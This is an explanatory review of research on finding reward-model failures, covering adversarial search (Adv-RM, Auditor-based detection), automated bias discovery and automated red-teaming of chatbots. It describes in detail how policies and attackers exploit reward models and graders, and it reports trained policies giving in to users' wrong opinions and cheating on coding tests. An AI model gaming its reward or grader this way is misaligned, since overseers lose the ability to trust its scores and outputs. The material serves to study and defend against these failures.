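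The uncertainty estimate does find errors. Across RM-Bench, sending the uncertain pairs achieved 69% of the improvement available from sending every pair, compared with 45% for random pairs. The hard comparisons, which test whether an appealing style misleads a model, are closer to the failures that a policy would exploit. The small model did worse than chance on them, so style was systematically misleading it. On these comparisons, sending the uncertain pairs achieved 60% of the available improvement, compared with 42% for random pairs. The remaining 40% was in pairs that were not sent because the small model's uncertainty about them was too low.

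The effect on trained policies was smaller. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% with no judge.

Xu and colleagues use each verdict immediately to update the policy and do not retrain the small model on it. This can stop the policy from exploiting an error in that comparison, but the small model will make the same error next time. They describe retraining the small model on the verdicts as a natural extension, which would turn the method into active learning.

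### Overrated answers or close calls?

Standard theory favours comparisons whose outcome is uncertain. In a linear reward model, the expected information from a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the answers' features, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to the other. $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) bases its selection rules on this measure and recommends varied pairs with moderate differences in reward.

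The calculation assumes that the reward model's predictions are roughly right. Suppose the model gives a flattering falsehood a 99% chance of beating an honest answer, but labellers would choose the falsehood only 20% of the time. Based on the 99% figure, labelling this comparison should change the model almost not at all. In fact, four labels in five would contradict the prediction, and each would produce a large correction. Rules based on the model's uncertainty are least likely to select such comparisons for labelling.

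The published examples fit this account. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe one prompt in detail, on which double Thompson sampling recovered from a wrong prediction while a rule without uncertainty did not. The simulator preferred the better answer only 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.3 points. Identifying the better answer by labelling that pair alone would take roughly 170 labels. One of Asghari and colleagues' high-variance pairs consists of "positive" and "Neutral" as judgments of a sentence's tone. The rule picked this pair before the heads had learned from any labels, so the example shows that the rule can find answers with different meanings, but not that it can find a reward model's mistakes.

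Rules that include the highest-scoring answer in each query are more likely to catch an overrated one, but this depends on which answer it is compared with. In the earlier example, answer E is worth 0 but scored at 5. Suppose that C and D are worth −2 and A is worth 2. Double reverse Thompson sampling would compare E with C or D, and the labeller would usually prefer E, which would seem to confirm its high score. A comparison with A would usually go against E and reveal the error. Melikidze and colleagues' two rules may therefore train policies well but leave some overrated answers undetected, because they tend to pair them with weak answers.

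Win rates and benchmark scores do not distinguish these cases. It would be more direct to count how often a label contradicts the reward model's confident prediction that a high-scoring answer is better, separately for each query rule and for random pairs.

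## Can a search be aimed at a reward model's failures?

A query rule is unlikely to find failures that the policy almost never samples. The search agents that Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 might do better. Like red teams, they would look for weaknesses in the reward model, and people would review the cases they found and add them to the training data. Leike's group warned that even if this worked, it might take more labels than developers could afford.

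Such an agent needs its own reward, which is hard to define. A program can compute the proxy reward, but nobody knows an answer's true value until someone judges it. Researchers have to use a stand-in for the true value, and their choice largely determines which failures the search can find.

### Four targets for a search

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) made the first direct comparison of search targets. Its method, ReQueST, is for agents that act in an environment, such as a car on a track. ReQueST first learns to predict what follows each action, then uses these predictions to generate short episodes. A user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and can therefore mark a state as unsafe before the agent has been there. An ensemble of four networks learns from the labels, and its average prediction $\bar p$ determines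 the reward.

For an invented episode $\tau$ with $T$ steps, the four targets are

$$J_u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathrm{KL}(p_{i,t}\,\|\,\bar p_t), \qquad J_+ = \sum_t \hat R_t, \qquad J_- = -J_+, \qquad J_n = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau'\in D} d(\tau,\tau')$$

$J_u$ measures uncertainty as the average divergence between each network's prediction $p_i$ and the ensemble's. $J_+$ is the total predicted reward $\hat R$, so maximising it shows the user the behaviour the reward model rates highest. $J_-$ shows the user the behaviour the model rates lowest. $J_n$ measures novelty as the average distance $d$ from the episodes $D$ that already have labels. Only $J_+$ directly targets overrated behaviour, and it can find confident errors because it doesn't use the uncertainty estimate.

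The search maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode under the learned model of the environment. A large $\lambda$ keeps the episodes realistic, while $\lambda = 0$ allows impossible ones.

In one task, an agent moved around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The first labels came from a few demonstrations that started in the lower left corner. Steps on the way to the goal were neutral and steps inside it were good. Because the good states lay further up and to the right than the neutral ones, the reward model extrapolated that states past the goal in that direction were also good. The first high-reward queries therefore landed in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it, and later high-reward queries clustered inside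 the goal. Uncertainty queries clustered along the edges of the goal and the trap, where the ensemble had not yet learned the exact boundaries.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that labelled only what an agent did during training. Those agents started near the goal and never learned about the trap, so they failed 75% of the time when they later started from the opposite corner. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. The researchers had designed the task to show this advantage. When the agent started from its usual corner, ReQueST did about as well as the simpler methods or worse.

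A better test of the search targets is to compare them with random episodes from the same learned model of the environment. ReQueST needed fewer labels than random episodes in navigation and in recognising handwritten digits, and did much better in a car racing game. Reddy and colleagues then removed one target at a time:

| Task | Effect of removing a target |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Removing uncertainty hurt. Removing novelty hurt at first but helped later. The task did not use the two reward targets. |
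| Navigation | Removing uncertainty hurt. Removing any one of the others did not. |
| Car racing | Removing low reward hurt most, because the car rarely left the road unless the search looked for such cases. |

In navigation, removing the high-reward target made no difference, even though the queries aimed at it had exposed the false extrapolation. The novelty queries also went to the corners of the map, so they would probably have exposed the same error. The measure of success was the reward model's average accuracy over the whole map, which gives no extra weight to the overrated states that a policy would seek out.

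Novelty queries tended to be repetitive, clustering around a few digits in the digits task and showing the car standing still in car racing. The distance formula may partly explain this. It gives −1 for an exact copy of a labelled state and 0 for a very distant state, then averages over all the labelled data. With 100 labelled examples, repeating one of them exactly lowers the novelty score by at most 0.01.

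The best level of realism also depended on the task. Navigation needed $\lambda = 0$, digits worked best with an intermediate value, and car racing worked best when every episode obeyed the learned rules of the game. Without that restriction, the racing episodes were incomprehensible. Simulated users with access to the true reward supplied the labels in navigation and racing, so these experiments did not test whether people can judge strange episodes.

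*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the ReQueST approach with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent about 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to predict it. One contractor then rated 500 random episodes, followed by 200 that the search had optimised, half for high predicted reward and half for low. The ratings took about 10 hours in total. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the falls under ReQueST were the contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three but fell more than 900 times while learning.

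Rahtz and colleagues dropped the uncertainty and novelty targets. Their main comparisons varied the type of feedback and the exploration data but not the search, so they don't show how much the 200 optimised episodes contributed. The method also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise.

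### A high score from one model and a low score from another

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, turned the idea into a search for language models. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy, a language model whose only purpose is to produce answers that a target reward model overrates. A second reward model takes the place of the unknown true value. The adversarial policy's reward is

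$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's score, both on a standardised scale. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

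Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding the size of the disagreement, but this could lead to answers that both models like to different degrees. They therefore gave the second model's score a weight $\lambda$ of 8 to 12, which makes a low score from that model the main goal. With $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 100$, five invented answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Size of disagreement | Adv-RM reward | Same, without threshold |
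|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models agree | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Excellent, but one model likes it more | 4 | 2 | 2 | −16 | −16 |
| Bad, and only the target overrates it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Nonsense that both models reject | −1 | −6 | 5 | −101 | 59 |
| Bad, and both models overrate it | 3 | 3 | 0 | −27 | −27 |

Adv-RM gives the highest reward to the answer that only the target overrates. A search for disagreement alone would choose the nonsense.

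Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained two smaller reward models on its labels, differing only in their random seeds, and ran the search against one of them, the target. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial answer higher than an ordinary one and the gold model scored it lower. A stricter test required the target's score to be above average and the gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

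| Method | Success on training prompts | Strict success on training prompts | Success on new prompts | Strict success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain overoptimization | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |

To test plain overoptimization, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Letting a policy exploit a reward model can therefore be a slow way to find clear failures, even when no labeller interrupts it.

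They then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Four people compared 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced them:

| Target | Adv-RM | Plain overoptimization | Replacing words with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

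The failures were easy for a person to see. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long answers that had gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model worked only weakly on the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Developers would therefore have to repeat the search for each reward model.

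Language models were less reliable judges than people. DeepSeek-R1 judged 71% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool the judges too. Llama 405B is from the same model family as the attacked model, so it may share some of that model's weaknesses.

### Why disagreement is not enough

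In the gold-model experiment, Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicted quality. Its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 for ordinary answers, which made it almost useless there, and −0.70 for answers from the adversarial policy. The target gave the two groups similar scores, so the difference in correlation did not arise from the target scoring one group higher. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreement can help find bad answers, but that penalising small disagreements during training may mostly add noise.

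Removing the requirement that adversarial answers meet the score threshold cut the strict success rate from 93% to 0%. The rate was 73% without the final filter, which kept only the most suspicious answers, and 16% without the extra weight on the second model's score.

The strict test requires a high score from the target, so part of the drop to zero follows from the definition of success. That definition is right for this purpose because two reward models can disagree widely about nonsense, but if both give it low scores, training a policy on either one won't reinforce it. An exploration bonus for disagreement alone sends the policy to wherever the models differ most, which may be far from any answer that training would otherwise reinforce. The high-score condition restricts the search to answers that a policy would learn to exploit.

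Searching for strange text isn't enough to find failures either. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that random text scored badly on a leading reward model, while meaningless text optimised for a high score usually scored higher than good reference answers.

The newest experiment on disagreement has no high-score condition. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained two language models, a Leader and a Follower, to play a game against an ensemble of five preference models, which predict the better of two answers without scoring each one separately. The Leader writes an answer meant to cause little disagreement in the ensemble. The Follower sees that answer and writes an alternative meant to cause as much disagreement as possible. A language model acted as an oracle, supplying the true preferences.

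Disagreement predicted error moderately well on existing pairs of answers. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all pairs and on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement. The researchers then compared the trained Leader and Follower with the same two models before training. They counted a comparison as high-disagreement if its disagreement would have put it in the top tenth for the untrained models.

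| Share of all comparisons | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement, and the ensemble is wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The ensemble is wrong, at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Formenti and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where training more than doubled the number of errors a developer could find by looking for disagreement. But labels usually cost more than generating text, so errors found per label matter more, and by that measure the search did worse. About 30% of the trained models' high-disagreement comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained models. Even labelling the untrained models' comparisons at random would have found an error 34% of the time.

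Many of these errors could be near-ties that hardly matter, so we can count only those where the oracle's preference was above 80%. By that count, errors still make up a smaller share of the trained models' high-disagreement comparisons, about a fifth against a quarter. This may be partly because the Leader learned to write answers that are easy to compare. The result shows that a search can raise disagreement without making each label more useful. The experiment did not include a high-score condition, so it does not prove that one would have helped.

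### Training on what the search finds

Bukharin and colleagues used the adversarial answers to retrain the reward model. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average and marked the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, though other kinds of search might still find failures.

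Nobody checked the added pairs individually. Bukharin and colleagues considered this safe because the attacks succeeded so often. Skipping the check avoids the labelling cost that worried Leike's group, but it also removes the human review in the original proposal. If the success rate were 79%, as it was for the largest reward model, people would not have supported the label on about one pair in five.

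With the gold model as judge, policies trained against the new reward models reached only a slightly higher best gold reward, but they lost much less of it when training continued. With human preference data, training against the new models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as training against an ordinary reward model. A much simpler method also did well. It adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and a random answer to a different prompt, and could be combined with Adv-RM.

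The new reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that its most heavily adversarially trained reward model was less accurate than the original on ordinary held-out comparisons, yet policies trained against it were better and tended to stay closer to their starting point. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons can therefore miss most of the benefit of fixing overrated answers.

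In Adv-RM, adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial answers are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. Once the policy that generates these answers finds a trick that works, such as leaving out punctuation, its reward doesn't encourage it to look for another.

Two rounds of the Adv-RM search also took three times as much computing as an ordinary run. An ordinary run, which trains one reward model and one policy, took 224 hours of computing on A100 chips. Each round of Adv-RM trains another adversarial policy and another reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672 hours.

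### Errors that both models share

Adv-RM can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues list this among its limitations. Training with its formula also steers the adversarial policy away from these shared errors, which ensembles already tend to miss. In the invented example, the bad answer that both models overrate scores −27, lower than the −9 for a good answer on which they agree.

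Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replaced the second reward model with a detector. A policy called the Hacker looks for answers with a high score from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

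$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

with a KL penalty to keep its answers readable. If $\lambda_A = 1$, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be good loses about 0.1 points, while one it considers 1% likely to be good loses 4.6. As the Auditor improves, the Hacker has to find exploits that are harder to detect.

The Auditor learns what good answers look like from the preferred answers in the comparison data, which are first checked against known correct results. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer to the same prompt and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in a different way than the preferred answer's do. In a test on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, the reward model gave the good answers an average score of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

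Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of using the results. For a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how often it gave in to a user's wrong opinion and how often it cheated on coding tests:

| Training | Gives in to the user | Cheats on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
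| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model, with lower rewards for answers the Auditor suspects | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The two retrained reward models give the fairest comparison of the searches, and retraining on the Hacker's answers helped by about 4 points more on each measure. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share because they learned from the same data. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because the searches also differ in other ways. Most of the remaining improvement came from using the Auditor during training rather than from finding better examples.

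A search for one kind of failure can also find others. A Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tests gave in to users' wrong opinions 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although its training did not reward this.

The Auditor's standard for a good answer depends on the comparison data. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that come from the data themselves.

### Starting from answers of known quality

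Another way to deal with the unknown true value of an answer is to settle whether answers will be good or bad before the search begins. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) train a policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it reliably gives bad answers. At each step, they choose among the policy's most likely next words, mainly by the reward model's score, with a term to keep the text fluent. This should produce a bad answer with a high score. Choosing words for low scores from a well-behaved policy produces good answers with low scores. The method, called REFORM, needs only one reward model, so it could in principle find errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

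Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, where other language models could usually judge whether an answer was harmful. REFORM was better than random changes and prompted rewrites at finding good answers that the reward model underrated. It was about as good as these simpler methods at finding bad answers that the reward model overrated, which are the ones a policy would exploit. After they retrained the reward model with failure cases created from 5% of the training pairs, it was on average more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and it remained about as accurate on ordinary comparisons.

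A search can also look for general patterns instead of individual answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them by changing the answers accordingly. From only 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspected weaknesses, including preferences for redundant detail, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on examples of these patterns improved three reward models on two tests of bias. One explanation can cover many answers that look different, which may help with the lack of variety that limited Adv-RM. But a preference for numerical statements of uncertainty may be correct when the numbers are accurate, so someone still has to decide which patterns are errors.

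## What has automated red-teaming shown about searching for novelty?

Adv-RM's search gained little from finding another trick once it had one that worked. Developers who test chatbots met the same problem earlier and tried to solve it by rewarding novelty. In automated red-teaming, they train one language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another model, the target, misbehave. A classifier scores the target's replies, for example by estimating the probability that a reply is hateful, and the attacker trains on that score. The attacker is therefore a policy, and the classifier is its reward model, which is usually frozen. No new labels correct a frozen classifier, so red-teaming tests novelty bonuses where theory gives the least reason to trust them.

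### Why attackers repeat themselves

If a thousand different prompts would all work, an attacker that has found one gains nothing by finding the rest. A KL penalty, which keeps the attacker close to its starting model, adds variety only if it is strong. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used a coefficient of 0.001 with scores between 0 and 1. With those settings, the exact solution to the training objective raises the probability of a prompt with an average score of 0.91 about 22,000 times as much as that of a prompt with an average score of 0.90. A stronger penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, because the starting model was bad at red-teaming.

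In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the loss of attack diversity using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The 14-billion-parameter attacker was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for success. After 24 updates, the average distance between its attacks on the same subject had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value in three runs, while the attacker's success rate kept rising.

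A follow-up by Tava (2026), *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, examined why attacks become less diverse. From the start, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure, so rewarding success steers the attacker towards attacks like those that have already worked.

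The follow-up also compared a frozen target with one that was retrained after every second attacker update. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its original spread against the retrained target, but only 50% against the frozen one. Repairing failures between rounds may therefore help keep a search from narrowing. However, each condition was run only once, and the three earlier runs, which also retrained the target, show that retraining only delays the narrowing.

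### Rewarding new prompts

Hong and colleagues added three bonuses to the attacker's reward. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the reward becomes

$$R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \lambda_E\log\pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{text}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

where $R$ is the classifier's score. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus. $B_{\text{text}}$ falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. As with curiosity rewards in games, repetition uses up the last two bonuses.

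The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Hong and colleagues compared it with plain reinforcement learning, with a method that rewards varied replies from the target, and with untrained attackers given instructions or examples. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the bonuses produced much more varied prompts than the other reinforcement learning methods, and these prompts drew about as many toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the bonuses also increased the share of toxic replies. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped more there because effective prompts were harder to find.

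Rewarding varied replies worked less well, because the attacker could keep sending similar prompts that drew different replies. The entropy bonus alone did not reduce the overlap in wording either. It makes the attacker more random but does not depend on what the attacker has already tried.

The best-known result concerns a chat version of Llama 2, which had given no toxic replies in its developers' own test. Hong and colleagues' attacker found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labelled toxic. However, several of the published replies are only strange corrections. One, which the classifier gave a 51% probability of being toxic, denies that college football is a real activity. Another, at 85%, claims that a child cannot do anything for a parent. A third, at 88%, denies that a Chinese cook has a personal life, which some readers might find offensive.

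At least some of the 196 cases therefore look like classifier errors rather than toxic replies from Llama 2. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack the model, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues conclude that automated search finds cases people overlook. But the people were trying to provoke toxic replies, while the automated attacker was rewarded for any reply the classifier scored highly, so it may have done better partly by finding the classifier's mistakes. Human ratings of the 196 replies would show how many were toxic.

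### How attackers exploit a novelty bonus

A novelty bonus can also reward repetition. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiveR-CT* that a bonus based on average similarity to all earlier prompts changes more slowly as the history grows. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier prompts, and a new ordinary prompt has an average similarity of 0.3 to them, while an unusual prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to every ordinary one. The attacker could repeat the unusual prompt about 220 times before new ordinary prompts earned a larger bonus. With 10,000 earlier prompts, it could repeat it about 2,200 times.

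Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt only with its $k$ nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. Once the history contains $k$ copies of a prompt, another copy gets the lowest possible bonus, no matter how long the history is.

They also stop rewarding the attacker for maximizing the classifier score, which they regard as a cause of overoptimization. A reply that scores 0.96 isn't reliably worse than one that scores 0.83, and people might rank them in the opposite order. Their attacker only has to keep its average score above a threshold, and training automatically adjusts the weight on this requirement. Compared with Hong and colleagues' method, they report less overoptimization and more varied attacks at the same success rates.

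Attackers can exploit the measure of variety in other ways. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker could easily look more diverse by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they introduced a length penalty.

### Choosing goals separately from attacks

Beutel and colleagues divided the task into two steps. A language model first generates a wide range of goals, each with a yes/no question for checking whether a reply achieves it. Reinforcement learning then trains one attacker to pursue whichever goal it is given. Much of the variety comes from the goals, so the attacker doesn't have to discover every kind of failure.

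In the fullest version, the attacker makes several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts as input. Its reward for a later attempt is the success score multiplied by scores for brevity and for differing in style from its earlier attempts. In tests on unsafe content, the success score was the average of the results from the goal's yes/no question and OpenAI's general moderation classifier.

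The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers averaged the results over ten attempts at each of 654 new goals:

| Attacker | Variety of attacks | Success by the general classifier | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown an example | 0.24 | 1% | Not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity bonuses | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal-specific rewards | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
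| Goal-specific rewards, several attempts | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, with a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

The low figures in the last column show that we can infer little about the range of failures found from a 96% success rate. They don't prove that the attackers fooled the general classifier, because a reply can be unsafe without achieving the assigned goal, and the rewards for plain reinforcement learning and curiosity didn't depend on goals.

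Even the attackers with goal-specific rewards mostly ignored their goals. Satisfying the general classifier alone earned half the success score, because the score was an average. Beutel and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or another tool's output, and measured success there only by the goal's own question. Success rose from 2% for the untrained attacker to between 32% and 42% for the trained ones, which kept almost all of the untrained attacker's variety.

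The comparison is somewhat unfair to the curiosity bonuses. The attacker that used them did well on its first attempt but worse on later ones, which it wasn't trained for, and its results varied greatly across three runs. But when Beutel and colleagues read its attacks, they found them fairly uniform despite the higher variety score.

Unlike adding the scores, multiplying them also keeps a harmless prompt from ranking high just because it is new. Suppose a repeated attack scores 0.95 for success and 0.05 for novelty, while a harmless new prompt scores 0.02 and 1.0. The harmless prompt has the higher sum (1.02 to 1.00), but the attack has the higher product (about 0.05 to 0.02). A new attack that scored 0.8 on both measures would rank first under either rule. Hong and colleagues, who add the scores, warn that the novelty weights need tuning so that novelty doesn't dominate.

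### When the attacker beats its grader

Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can appear successful by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from early experiments at NVIDIA, in which a single automatic detector supplied the reward for each goal. The detector for malicious software checked only whether the reply contained code, because deciding whether code is harmful is much harder. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script for security purposes, and ordinary code in the reply counted as a success. The attacker could also learn to copy an example attack if its instructions contained one.

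The final system trains on 15 goals at once. A large language model writes five yes/no questions for each goal, and another model uses them to judge the replies. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking with this set-up. The attacker's success rate on new prompts for these goals was 34% before training and 85% after. A larger model graded this test using the same questions, so the test would not reveal a flaw in the questions.

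A more independent test used goals that were absent from training, with separate detectors as graders. Success rose only from 21% to 29%. The smaller gain may mean that the attacker had partly learned to satisfy its training grader, but the change in goals could also explain it. The detectors also missed code in some programming languages and wrongly counted as successes some replies in which the target refused the actual request but supplied related code.

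Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results when they added a diversity reward, which favoured attacks unlike a fixed set written by the untrained model. With one group of settings, the attacks became more varied and worked better on new goals but slightly worse on the training goals. With the settings that had previously produced the best attacker, training collapsed and the success rate became extremely low. They could not explain the collapse and ran each version only once. It may have happened because the diversity reward and the original reward had equal weight, so text unlike any attack could earn the diversity reward without ever succeeding. Repeating such text would not have reduced its reward, because the comparison set never changed.

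### Searching for biases in a reward model

Red-teaming methods search for individual prompts, but a reward model's failures often follow patterns that can be described in a sentence. Fein and colleagues mostly tested for biases that other researchers had already described, though they also found that the order of answers could matter. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose and test possible biases without a starting list.

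For a trait $A$, such as "ends with a friendly phrase", a language model rewrites answers to add the trait while changing as little else as possible. Two numbers then describe the trait:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\big], \qquad J(A) = P(\text{judge prefers } y_{\text{with }A})$$

The trait counts as a bias if the reward model favors it ($R(A) > 0$) and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not ($J(A) < 0.5$). Adv-RM uses a similar pair of scorers to find individual answers.

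The search begins with answers from six language models and their scores. Another model suggests traits that are more common in the high-scoring answers. The program keeps the traits with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$, requests variations on them and repeats the process. The remaining traits must then pass statistical tests on new prompts with three different rewriting models, followed by a manual check that people would dislike the trait.

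Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2 at the time. They found 17 candidates across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them remained significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts.

The strangest candidate was putting three spaces between words. The search reached it from a suggestion about spelling mistakes, which was prompted by a single answer with a typo. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with spelling mistakes, and even lower scores to the next variation, repeated words. Scores rose only at the third step, when the search tried extra spaces. A search that kept only the highest-reward traits at each step could have missed this candidate.

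A more serious bias concerned questions about events that never happened. After the search suggested that invented quotations from officials raised the score, Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general and found that they raised it by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means labellers should prefer the answer with invented details about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. If people agree with the judge, the reward model is making these errors with high confidence.

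With the same total of 320 candidates, five rounds of refinement found more and stronger biases than a single round of suggestions. Each version had only one run, so this is weak evidence. In another test, the researchers planted known biases in a reward model's scores. The first round of suggestions could detect even a weak bias, but only if some sampled answers had the trait and others didn't. Later variations can find traits that no sampled answer has, as happened with the triple spaces.

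*RewardExplainer* trains an explainer model to suggest traits that explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. To test a suggestion, a language model adds the trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. The explainer then trains on suggestions that passed and others that failed. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

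Passing shows only that a trait affects the score, and *RewardExplainer* left it to another language model to decide which traits are biases. One way to check that judgment is to retrain the reward model on examples of the suspected biases and compare the result with training on the same amount of ordinary data. For one reward model, accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted examples and to 74.8% with ordinary data. On a test of judging biases, it rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with the targeted examples and to 65.1% with ordinary data. For the Skywork model, the targeted examples beat ordinary data by less than half a percentage point on both tests. The suspected biases therefore seem to be real weaknesses in some reward models, but much of the improvement on the hacking test came from extra training data of any kind.

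### From chatbots to reward models

Searches for reward model failures should also tend to repeat successful attacks, because this tendency comes from rewarding success alone. Dividing the search by subject should help as well. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts, so a search that averages over all prompts could miss the bias.

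A success rate is less informative for a reward model than for a chatbot. People can usually tell whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, even if a classifier gets it wrong. But a high reward is a failure only if the answer doesn't deserve it, so Wang and colleagues' search, like Adv-RM, needs a second scorer for comparison and misses any bias that both scorers share.

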